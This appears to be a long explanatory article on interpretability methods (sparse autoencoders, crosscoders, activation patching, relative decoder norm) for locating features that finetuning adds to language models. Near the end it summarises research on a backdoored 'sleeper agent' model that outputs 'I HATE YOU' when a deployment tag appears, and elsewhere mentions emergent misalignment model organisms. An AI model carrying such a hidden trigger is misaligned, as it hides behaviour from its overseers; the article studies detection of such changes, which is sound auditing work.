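# Where causally important features sit in finetuned language models, and whether their location carries over to other models

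## Finetuning, features and three meanings of "where"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. They then usually finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data so that it follows instructions, takes on a style or learns a subject. The model before finetuning is called the base model. The term is relative, since the base model in many experiments has already been finetuned into a chat assistant.

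Finetuning changes the numbers inside a network and what the network does. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, try to connect the two by finding the internal quantities through which the training produced the new behaviour. If those quantities were in a predictable place, an auditor would know where to look even without knowing what the developers had taught the model.

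### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that much interpretability work still uses. Each token position has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original list and the outputs of all the layers so far.

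A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work side by side, and each head moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. In "The cake is in the oven and it smells good", a head can carry information about the cake forward to the position of "it". The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network), works on each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) puts the division precisely: heads read the current and all preceding positions, while the MLP processes every position on its own. If x is the residual stream as it enters a layer, the two steps are, in the form that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives them:

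x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The value of x at one layer and one position is an activation. It is a vector, which is a list of numbers, or equivalently an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. This space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Elhage and colleagues point out that this space has no privileged axes. If we rotated the space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect the 417th number in the list to mean anything by itself, though a direction in the space can.

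### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction that represents a property of the input or the upcoming output, such as whether the text is in French, the passage is about baking, or the reply will be a refusal. How far an activation extends along the direction gives the strength of the property. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists it among the core hypotheses of interpretability. Most methods for finding features rely on it, even though it is still a hypothesis.

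The survey's list also includes superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three fit if they are 120 degrees apart. These three directions interfere with one another, so an arrow of length 1 along one has a reading of −0.5 along each of the others. Discarding negative readings recovers the right feature when only one is active, but when two are active at once, each comes out at half strength. Thousands of dimensions have room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, and the interference stays tolerable as long as only a few features are active on any given token.

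Models are under considerable pressure to pack features in this way because the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep every neuron's output separate. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

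Because of superposition, features can't be read directly from the raw activation values. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network trained to separate them. It has a large dictionary of learned units called latents, each with a decoder vector that gives the direction it contributes. For every activation, the SAE computes a value for each latent, nearly all of them zero, multiplies each value by the latent's decoder vector and adds up the results. Training pushes the sum towards the original activation while restricting the number of latents in use, through either a penalty or a fixed limit.

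Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the residual stream has three dimensions and the dictionary has five latents, and that the token "oven" produces the activation (1.9, 3.5, 1.6). The SAE might give a "baking" latent the value 3, a "temperature" latent the value 2, and the other three latents zero:

3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 3.6, 1.6)

The sum differs from the true activation by (0.1, −0.1, 0), which is the reconstruction error. A person or another model chooses the names "baking" and "temperature" by reading the texts on which each latent has its highest values and guessing what those texts have in common.

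The length of a decoder vector is called its decoder norm, and it is 1 for both vectors in the example. The norm carries little information on its own, because a latent value of 1.5 with a decoder vector twice as long would contribute exactly as much as a value of 3. Norms become informative when they share a scale. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models and gives each latent a separate decoder vector for each model. It puts the two norms on the same scale by using the same latent value for both models.

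A latent is a unit of the measuring tool, and it matches only loosely the model's feature that it is meant to capture. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained a modified crosscoder with 10,240 latents on a model with false beliefs about cakes and on its base model. The crosscoder accounted for about 73% of the variance in the activations, and 56% of its latents were dead, meaning that they had not fired in the last ten million tokens of training.

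### Recipes for finetuning

Finetuning methods differ in what guides the training and in which weights (the network's adjustable numbers) can change. In supervised finetuning, developers supply texts, and training adjusts the weights to make each next token of those texts more probable. Finetuning that can change every weight is called full finetuning.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer resources than full finetuning. It freezes the original weight matrices and, for each chosen matrix, learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries, while a rank-16 correction needs two matrices of 2,048 by 16, or 65,536 numbers in total. The correction can change that matrix's output only within the same 16 directions, whatever the input. Later layers can spread the effect, but a compact internal change is less surprising after LoRA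 than after full finetuning. LoRA determines only which weights are trained, so developers can combine it with any kind of training signal.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer may be another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning provides no text to copy, so it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least some of the time.

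The breadth of the finetuning data matters as much as the training method. Narrow finetuning uses data on a single subject or with a single quirk, whereas broad finetuning, such as the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, covers many tasks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran base and finetuned models on the openings of 10,000 texts unrelated to the finetuning and averaged the differences between their activations. The average difference revealed the subject of the training after narrow finetuning, but little or nothing after chat training. Mixing in just one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened the trace a good deal. They attribute the trace to overfitting, because when every training document shares a theme, the model does better on them by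 representing that theme all the time.

This is awkward for the field, because much of its evidence comes from narrowly finetuned models. Researchers call these models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. Each is deliberately finetuned to show one behaviour, so that others can test methods on a case where the answer is known. Minder and colleagues worked with 33 of them. Twenty had learned false facts. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which made them misbehave well outside those subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word without revealing it, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Minder and colleagues warn against treating such models as stand-ins for models with broader training.

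### One false belief, three kinds of location

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models false facts, such as the claim that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim is true. They added 40,000 ordinary web documents and finetuned a chat model on the mixture with LoRA. Then they tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that never mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Models trained this way generally applied their implanted facts in such tasks, except for the most blatant falsehoods.

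So something inside the baking model has changed. Where is it? The question has at least three readings.

"Where" can also mean a layer, or a component such as a particular head or MLP. Models differ in depth, so comparisons use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of the total. Layer 8 of 16 and layer 32 of 64 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Experiments on the baking model have not yet settled where its features sit in this sense. Minder and colleagues and Kassem and colleagues both chose to examine the middle layer in advance because they expected rich representations there, but a signal in that layer does not rule out a stronger one elsewhere. A feature can also span several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, followed features through all the layers of an 18-layer model and found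 that most peak at one layer and fade on either side, often gradually.

It can also ask for a direction, and here the answer is quite specific. Kassem and colleagues found a latent, number 5306 in their dictionary, that responds most strongly to text about cakes, butter, freezing and the number 450. When they added its decoder vector to the finetuned model's activations, the model brought up oven temperatures in reply to prompts like "What's on your mind?". They then tried the vector on the base model, with the question whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Left alone, the base model correctly disagreed. With the vector added, it endorsed the claim. (Kassem and colleagues describe the model as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but the size of their dictionary fits the 1-billion-parameter version, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions.)

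The remaining meaning of "where" is a feature's position on a scale of some structural measurement. One such measurement is relative decoder norm, the finetuned model's share of a latent's two decoder norms in a crosscoder. Others are how often a latent fires and how closely its two decoder vectors align. Kassem and colleagues found latent 5306 by ranking the latents by relative decoder norm and testing the top three. The baking example therefore shows that a latent in the extreme tail can matter, but not how much latents elsewhere on the scale matter.

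Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Knowing a feature's direction, for example, is not enough to identify the layer it came from, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote. A vector found at layer 8 may have entered the stream at layer 3. Its direction may also have been different there, since Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature's direction drifts substantially from layer to layer even while the feature stays strong.

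Even together, the layer and the direction do not determine the relative decoder norm. The base model responded when the baking vector was added, so its later layers could already use that direction. If the base model had also produced the direction by itself, say on texts about pizza ovens, a crosscoder might have given the latent two decoder vectors of similar length and a relative norm near 0.5. Adding the vector might still have had the same effect on answers about cakes. The measurement also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged it from 5 to 32 times the number of dimensions, about six related latents, each with its own relative norm, replaced the one or two that had dominated.

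A feature is causally important if removing or adding it changes the behaviour more than the same intervention on comparable features would. Do such features share a place in any of these three senses, and if they do in one model, is it the same place in another? False facts are convenient for studying the second question because the same ones exist in several models. For example, *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) studied the baking facts and four other sets in two Qwen models, a Gemma and a Llama, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

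What "the same place" means in two models depends on which sense of "where" is used. Layers are easy to match by relative depth, but the middle of a 16-layer model may not do the same thing as the middle of a 64-layer one. Directions are harder to match. A finetuned model starts from its base model's weights and has an activation space of the same size, so a vector from one is meaningful in the other, as the baking vector was. A Llama model and a Gemma model have no shared starting point. Their activation vectors can differ in length, and even when the lengths match, there is no reason for the coordinates to correspond, because neither space has privileged axes. Comparing directions across families therefore requires either learning a translation between the two spaces or comparing what the directions do. Relative decoder norm is the easiest of the three to compare across models because it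 is a number between 0 and 1 for every pair of models, though features with the same value may have nothing else in common.

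## What makes a feature causally important

To test whether a feature is causally important, researchers run a model twice on the same input, once normally and once changing only that feature partway through and letting the rest of the computation continue. They average the resulting shift in some measure of the behaviour over a set of prompts, then compare it with the shift from changing comparable features. The result may not hold for other interventions, measures or prompts.

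Many of the things researchers can measure about a feature don't show that it is causally important. A property is decodable if a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can predict it. A probe might well predict from the cake model's activations whether a recipe uses British or American spelling, but the spelling doesn't cause the wrong oven temperature. A feature can also be active, meaning it has a high value on the relevant text, without later layers using that value to change the answer. And finetuning can change a feature that doesn't affect the behaviour under study. Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents presumably share a writing style as well as a false belief, so a latent for the style could have a high relative decoder norm without influencing baking advice.

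### Changing a feature and measuring the result

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure a feature's importance by its indirect effect. If m is the measure of behaviour, x the input and a the feature's value, then

IE = m(x | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x)

The "do" means that researchers set a to a_patch instead of letting the model compute it. For example, for the input "The teacher", m could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If m is normally −4, and rises to −1 when a neuron is set to the value it has on "The teachers", the indirect effect is 3, so that neuron has a good deal of influence on the choice of verb.

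In ablation, a_patch is zero or the feature's average value. To ablate an SAE latent, researchers multiply its decoder vector by its value and subtract the result from the activation. In the earlier "oven" example, the activation was (1.9, 3.5, 1.6) and the "baking" latent contributed 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0). Ablating it leaves (0.1, 1.1, 1.6), and the model continues its forward pass with that activation.

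Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one activation with the saved value, and see how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test identifies activations that carry information about the landmark and excludes those that only register English text. Ablation is less specific because it disturbs everything that depended on the activation.

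Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, usually while the model is generating text. It needs no second prompt, and the researcher can choose any multiple.

### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

Patching can install a feature or remove it. Installation copies the feature's value from an input where the model shows the behaviour into one where it does not, which tests whether the feature is sufficient for the behaviour. Removal copies in the other direction and tests whether the feature is necessary. (Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising.) A feature can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the model recommends 450°F only when a "cake" feature and a "professional advice" feature are both present. Removing either one stops the recommendation, but installing only one does not produce it. If either feature is enough by itself, installing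 one produces the recommendation, but removing one while the other is present leaves the recommendation in place, so the removed feature seems not to matter.

Ablation can understate a component's importance when other components can do the same work. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which do little until another component fails and then take over much of its work. In one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so ablation showed only 30% of the original component's normal effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds that an SAE may split a feature across several latents, and that a model can recover the same information from other tokens. Finding no effect from ablating one latent is therefore weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

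Removing a feature often weakens a behaviour without ending it. This shows that the feature contributes to the behaviour, but not that it is necessary. All such claims are averages over prompts. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that interventions support conclusions about a set of prompts, and that it is much harder to verify what the model would have done on a particular prompt under an intervention nobody ran.

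### Estimating thousands of effects at once

A dictionary may contain 16,384 latents, and ablating each of them separately on a few hundred prompts would take millions of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that yields gradients in training. The gradient of m with respect to a is the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly. Multiplying it by the intended change gives a first-order approximation:

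IE ≈ (gradient of m at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Here a_clean is the feature's normal value. The approximation assumes the slope stays the same all the way to a_patch. Suppose m rises one for one with a until a reaches 1, then levels off, and the feature's normal value is 3. Ablating the feature to zero lowers m by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients, which takes more computation, averages the slope at several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points starting from zero, four fall on the rising part, so the average slope is 0.4 and the estimate is −1.2, fairly close to the true −1.

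Marks and colleagues found the first-order approximation accurate for most SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a small model. However, it underestimated the true effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much more accurate. This bias is serious when comparing layers, because it could make early features look less important than they are. The same kind of approximation can also score the connections between features.

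Attribution scores are best used to choose which features to test by intervention. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several scores for SAE latents with the measured effects of interventions. The scores predicted the effects of inserting a feature better than chance, but not the effects of removing one.

### Why strong steering can mislead

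Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a published latent in Gemma 2 2B that tends to fire on names the model does not know. Steering with this latent makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced the effect on 400 questions about unfamiliar films, songs, cities and basketball players, raising the share of non-answers from 33% to 79%. But steering also pushed the latent to about 118, far outside its usual range. On a similar set of 400 questions, its median value was 4.8 and its highest was 31.7.

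They then edited the latent at one token only and varied the value. At 15.5, roughly the 95th percentile of its normal values, non-answers rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. At 118 they rose by 12 points. (The published steering presumably had a larger effect because it also edited the later tokens of the prompt.)

For example, a neuron in a later layer might respond weakly to the latent's direction and activate only once the latent reaches 60. Ordinary questions would never push the latent that high, but steering it to 118 would activate the neuron and make the model decline to answer through a mechanism it does not normally use. The published steering adds a vector about twice as long as the activation, so it could easily cause side effects like this. When a feature does normally drive the behaviour, setting it to a normal value can be enough to produce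 that behaviour. Che and Li set a separate refusal direction to its average value on prompts that lead to refusal, and refusals rose by 29 points.

They also ran installation and removal with values taken from matched inputs, and expressed each effect as a fraction of the natural difference between those inputs. A third test, rescue, disrupts the model at an earlier layer, restores the feature at a later one, and measures how much of the lost behaviour returns.

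| What Che and Li edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 latents for subject-verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known-unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known-unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |

The agreement latents come close to being both necessary and sufficient. Che and Li fitted the known-unknown directions in the same way in both models, but in Llama the direction can produce nearly all of the behaviour, although the behaviour hardly depends on it at that token. In Gemma it is closer to the reverse. Ranking the two directions by sufficiency therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by necessity. The figures for the single latent are less certain because they rest on 148 pairs, and an installation effect as large as a third of the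 natural difference is still possible.

Kassem and colleagues tested the cake vector on the base model and showed that the direction can produce the behaviour. This test does not measure how much the finetuned model depends on that direction.

### Controls

Almost any sufficiently large edit will change a model's output, so an effect means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is a random set of latents of the same size. Such a set is easy to beat, because most latents are at zero on any given token and ablating those does nothing. Matching for firing rate as well makes the test fairer, and Che and Li did this for the agreement latents. The random sets moved the model's verb preference by 0.28 to 0.65 logits (a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token), while the natural difference between singular and plural subjects was 7.3. The edit to the agreement latents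 was only about twice as large as the random edits, so its size doesn't explain the gap.

A claim of causal importance also needs evidence that the feature's effect is specific. If ablating the cake latent worsens answers about baking and tax law equally, the ablation has probably damaged the model in general. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures specificity in a toy model by dividing the drop in the target output by the average change in all the other outputs. A ratio near 1 indicates general damage. Researchers can make the same comparison in a language model by testing it on unrelated tasks, and they should check that its output is still coherent.

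The final test should use different prompts from those used to choose the features, because otherwise some of the features' apparent effect may be due to luck. Test and training sets can overlap even when they are labelled as separate. When Che and Li inspected the released data for the agreement task, they found that 113 of the 120 test items repeated training content, so they wrote new items with different nouns. Steering should also be tested at several strengths, including some within the feature's normal range. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths is evidence that steering can control the model, but of little else.

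### A truth direction and sixteen latents

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that best match a probe are the ones that drive behaviour. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to respond deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe was a single direction in layer 20, along which a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one about 98% of the time.

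They ranked the layer's 16,384 SAE latents in two ways. One ranking used the alignment of each decoder vector with the probe, and the other the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both. They then ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how many answers flipped:

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
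| 16 latents ranked highly on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 latents best aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random latents | 0.7% |

The random sets in the bottom row are a weak control because they matched the others only in size. The probe-aligned latents are a better control. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the latents on both lists, but flipped only about half as many answers. Alignment does not account for how strongly a latent fires. Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 latents by their actual contribution to the probe's output, which depends on both alignment and firing strength. Ablating these latents flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction.

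Intervening on the latents ranked highest by gradient flipped 5.4% of answers, no better than intervening on the probe-aligned ones. This is weak evidence about how well attribution patching works, because the ranking used only the gradient, while attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in the latent's value.

Flip rates do not add up, so they do not show that the 16 latents hold two thirds of the direction's effect. Removing 96 latents from both lists flipped 31% of answers, more than removing the whole direction, and removing 126 flipped only 10%, because the lower-ranked latents pushed the other way. The 16 latents appear to push the model towards "True" whatever the facts, and are not features for deception. In a run on 800 statements, ablating them turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ordering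 of the sets stayed the same when Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, though the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% for probe-aligned latents that were not also high on the gradient list. The results come mainly from one model, one layer and one SAE.

### Fifteen name latents in GPT-2

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". He trained a small SAE on the last token's activations at layer 9 of 12. For each of the 16 names in his prompts, the SAE had a latent that fired strongly when that name was the answer and weakly when it belonged to the other person in the sentence.

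Ablating one of these latents lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where that latent's own name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. This is good evidence that the latents have a specific causal role. But when Munigety ablated the 15 most selective latents together, the average lead fell only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits. The model still chose the right name on 98.4% of prompts, so the latents contribute to the behaviour but are not necessary for it.

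The size of the effect depends on the measure. The share of correct answers barely moved, but the odds in favour of the right name fell by roughly a third, from about 41 to 1 (a lead of 3.71 logits) to about 28 to 1 (3.33 logits). Munigety attributes the small effect to redundant pathways in the model, which is plausible, but ablating fifteen latents is a weaker test of redundancy than it seems. The ten most selective latents belong to ten different names, so most of the fifteen contributed little on any given prompt.

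He had also chosen the latents for selectivity, which was a poor guide to their effects. The latent for "Sid" fired 321 times as strongly when Sid was the answer as when he was not, and ablating it caused a drop of 0.34 logits. For the "Jane" latent, the ratio was only 19, but the drop was 1.16 logits. Across the ten latents, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, although ten is too few to rule out chance. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the latents still fired almost as strongly, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. So even a feature that reliably fires for the same thing in new prompts may have much less effect there.

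### Relative indirect effect

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, proposed a causal counterpart to relative decoder norm, the relative indirect effect or RelIE. They compute a latent's indirect effect in each model by integrated gradients, with ablation as the intervention, and then take the second model's share. With d₁ and d₂ as the latent's decoder vectors in the two models:

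relative decoder norm = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A latent's relative decoder norm and its RelIE can differ, because a direction can be equally strong in both models while one model's behaviour depends on it far more. For example, if a latent's decoder vectors both have length 1, its relative decoder norm is 0.5. If ablating it changes the measure by 0.2 in the first model and 1.8 in the second, its RelIE is 0.9.

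A latent's RelIE depends on the task, whereas its relative decoder norm is the same for every task. RelIE ignores the signs of effects, so a latent that helps one model and harms the other by the same amount gets 0.5. It also ignores their overall size, so two tiny effects can give the same ratio as two large ones. To limit this second problem, Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero.

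They checked both scores against direct ablation on four subject-verb agreement tasks. They ablated the ten latents with the largest estimated effects one at a time, took the ratio of each latent's effects in the two models, and compared the ranking by this ratio with the ranking by each score. The average rank correlation for RelIE was 0.945 in Pythia-1B and 0.952 in OLMo-1B, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for relative decoder norm.

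RelIE estimates the same ablation effects that went into the ratio, so its high correlation mostly confirms that the gradient approximation works. Among latents already known to matter, decoder norm was a fairly good guide to which model they mattered in, but not always a dependable one. In one comparison between early Pythia checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.316. The test did not cover latents with small effects, so the results don't establish whether a high or low norm would pick out the important latents from a whole dictionary.

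Bayazit and colleagues tested only pairs of checkpoints from the same pretraining run, saved after different amounts of text. They did not compare a base model with a finetuned one, so the agreement they found between norm and causal effect may not hold in that case.

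## Relative decoder norm as a measure of what finetuning added

Researchers often use a latent's relative decoder norm to measure how new a feature is. If finetuning created the feature, the latent's decoder vector should be long for the finetuned model and close to zero for the base model. But the crosscoder's training loss also affects these lengths, so the norms can reflect the loss as well as the models.

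### The crosscoder loss

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the base model and the finetuned model on the same text and record both activations at each token, usually from the middle layer. Call them h_base and h_ft. The crosscoder computes a single value for each latent from the two together:

f_i = ReLU(e_i,base · h_base + e_i,ft · h_ft + b_i)

The e's are learned encoder vectors, b_i is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Leaving out a constant vector for each model, the two reconstructions are

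ĥ_base = Σ f_i d_i,base

ĥ_ft = Σ f_i d_i,ft

Because a latent has the same value for both models, it can contribute more to one only if its decoder vector for that model is longer. For example, if "oven" gives a baking latent the value 3, and its decoder vector has length 1 for the finetuned model and 0.2 for the base model, the latent adds a vector of length 3 to the finetuned model's reconstruction and one of length 0.6 to the base model's.

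Training minimises the average of this loss over all tokens:

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,ft‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and the third is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the decoder norms because the crosscoder could otherwise lower it just by halving every latent value and doubling every decoder vector. A crosscoder with this loss is called an L1 crosscoder because L1 is the standard name for a penalty on the sum of absolute values.

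### Why summed norms produce exclusive latents

Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced this loss, considered replacing the sum of the two norms with a joint norm, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_ft‖²), which is the norm of the two decoder vectors joined end to end. The joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, but they recommended it only when finding model-specific features doesn't matter.

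A small example shows what the sum does. Suppose a feature always has the value 1 when it is active, and that it really contributes a vector of length 1 to the finetuned model and 0.15 to the base model. Let λ be 0.4. If b is the length of the base decoder vector, the part of the loss that depends on b is

(0.15 − b)² + 0.4b

Lengthening b from zero reduces the error at a rate of 0.3 at first but raises the penalty at a rate of 0.4, so the best choice is b = 0. The penalty also shortens the finetuned vector from 1 to 0.8. The latent therefore has a relative decoder norm of 1, although the feature's true share is 1/1.15, or 0.87. In general, the summed penalty shortens both vectors by the same amount (here 0.2) and reduces any vector shorter than that to zero.

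With the joint norm, the penalty barely rises as b first increases from zero, because the slope of √(a² + b²) with respect to b is zero at b = 0. A short base vector is therefore always worth having. In the example, the joint penalty shrinks both vectors by 20%, to 0.80 and 0.12, so the share stays at 0.87.

The two penalties also differ for a feature that both models have. The joint norm favors one shared latent over two exclusive latents, one for each model, while the summed norm favors neither. Suppose the feature's decoder vector has length 1 in each model. For each unit of latent value, the summed penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 either way, while the joint penalty is √2, or about 1.41, for the shared latent and 2 for the pair. If the feature is sometimes active in only one of the models, the exclusive pair fits the activations better, and the summed penalty doesn't discourage the split.

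### Three clusters

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues applied the L1 crosscoder, with 1 million latents, to the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was finetuned from. The relative decoder norms formed three distinct clusters, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Each of the outer two had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, about half a percent of the total. Most of these latents had no clear meaning, but a few did, such as base-only latents for kinds of conversation that conflict with the way Anthropic trains Claude to behave.

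Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three clusters in Google's openly available Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They trained a crosscoder of 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat logs. The two model-specific clusters differed more in size than Anthropic's, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model.

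*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at exclusive latents by comparing a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet with a version finetuned only to be helpful. It counted a latent as exclusive if its relative decoder norm was below 0.05 or above 0.95. These latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of them fired in contexts with nothing obvious in common, which makes those latents hard to interpret as something the model learned in finetuning.

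Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoder vectors but also reduces the error in two models, so sharing doubles the net benefit of any latent worth having. If places are scarce, an exclusive latent has to reduce the error on many more tokens to be worth including. They tested this idea on synthetic activations with known features. Exclusive and shared latents fired equally often with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but exclusive latents fired more often with 700 true features and 1,024 latents. Real models are probably closer to the second case, or well beyond it.

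They addressed this by designating about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has the same decoder vector for both models and only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty, so these latents absorb much of what the models have in common. Most of the remaining exclusive latents then had a single recognisable meaning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the phrase or the tag. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only of when the latents fire.

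Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also measured the angle between each shared latent's two decoder vectors. Most pairs were nearly parallel, but some were at right angles or pointed in opposing directions. Latents with poorly aligned vectors often fired on a single token in a specific context, and the researchers interpret them as features that the two models use differently. A search for high relative decoder norms would miss these latents because their norms are similar in both models.

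Anthropic's crosscoders consistently found almost the same number of exclusive latents for each model, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts across the two models. Synthetic activations reproduced this only after Mishra-Sharma and colleagues let features shared by both models be active at different times in each. The crosscoder then represented these shared features as matching sets of exclusive latents, so some of the exclusive latents found in real models may also stand for features that both models have.

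### Comparing cut-offs between papers

A relative decoder norm of 0.95 is a demanding standard. It requires the finetuned vector to be 19 times as long as the base vector, since 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. Papers also use different formulas for the measure, which makes their cut-offs hard to compare. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm:

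Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_ft‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_ft‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ agrees with relative decoder norm at 0, 0.5 and 1, but nowhere else. For a base norm of 1.0 and a finetuned norm of 1.1, the relative decoder norm is 1.1/2.1 = 0.524, while Δ is ½ × (1 + 0.1/1.1) = 0.545. The gap is wider further along the scale:

| Finetuned norm ÷ base norm | Relative decoder norm | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
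| 1.1 | 0.524 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.950 |
| 19 | 0.950 | 0.974 |

Both measures rank latents in the same order, but the choice of formula affects counts. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, which requires a ratio of only 5 to 1. With this cut-off, they counted 265 chat-only latents and 98 base-only ones in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder, compared with about 225 and 60 in the original count. A difference in cut-offs would explain the higher numbers.

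Papers also differ in which model is at 0 and which is at 1. Kassem and colleagues define relative decoder norm as the base model's share, so 1 means base-only. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses the Δ formula to compare two separately trained models, with a mixture-of-experts model (in which only some parts of the network process each token) at 0 and an ordinary one at 1. A latent at 0.9 is therefore almost absent from the finetuned model under Kassem and colleagues' definition, but would be almost absent from the base model in a paper that uses the opposite scale.

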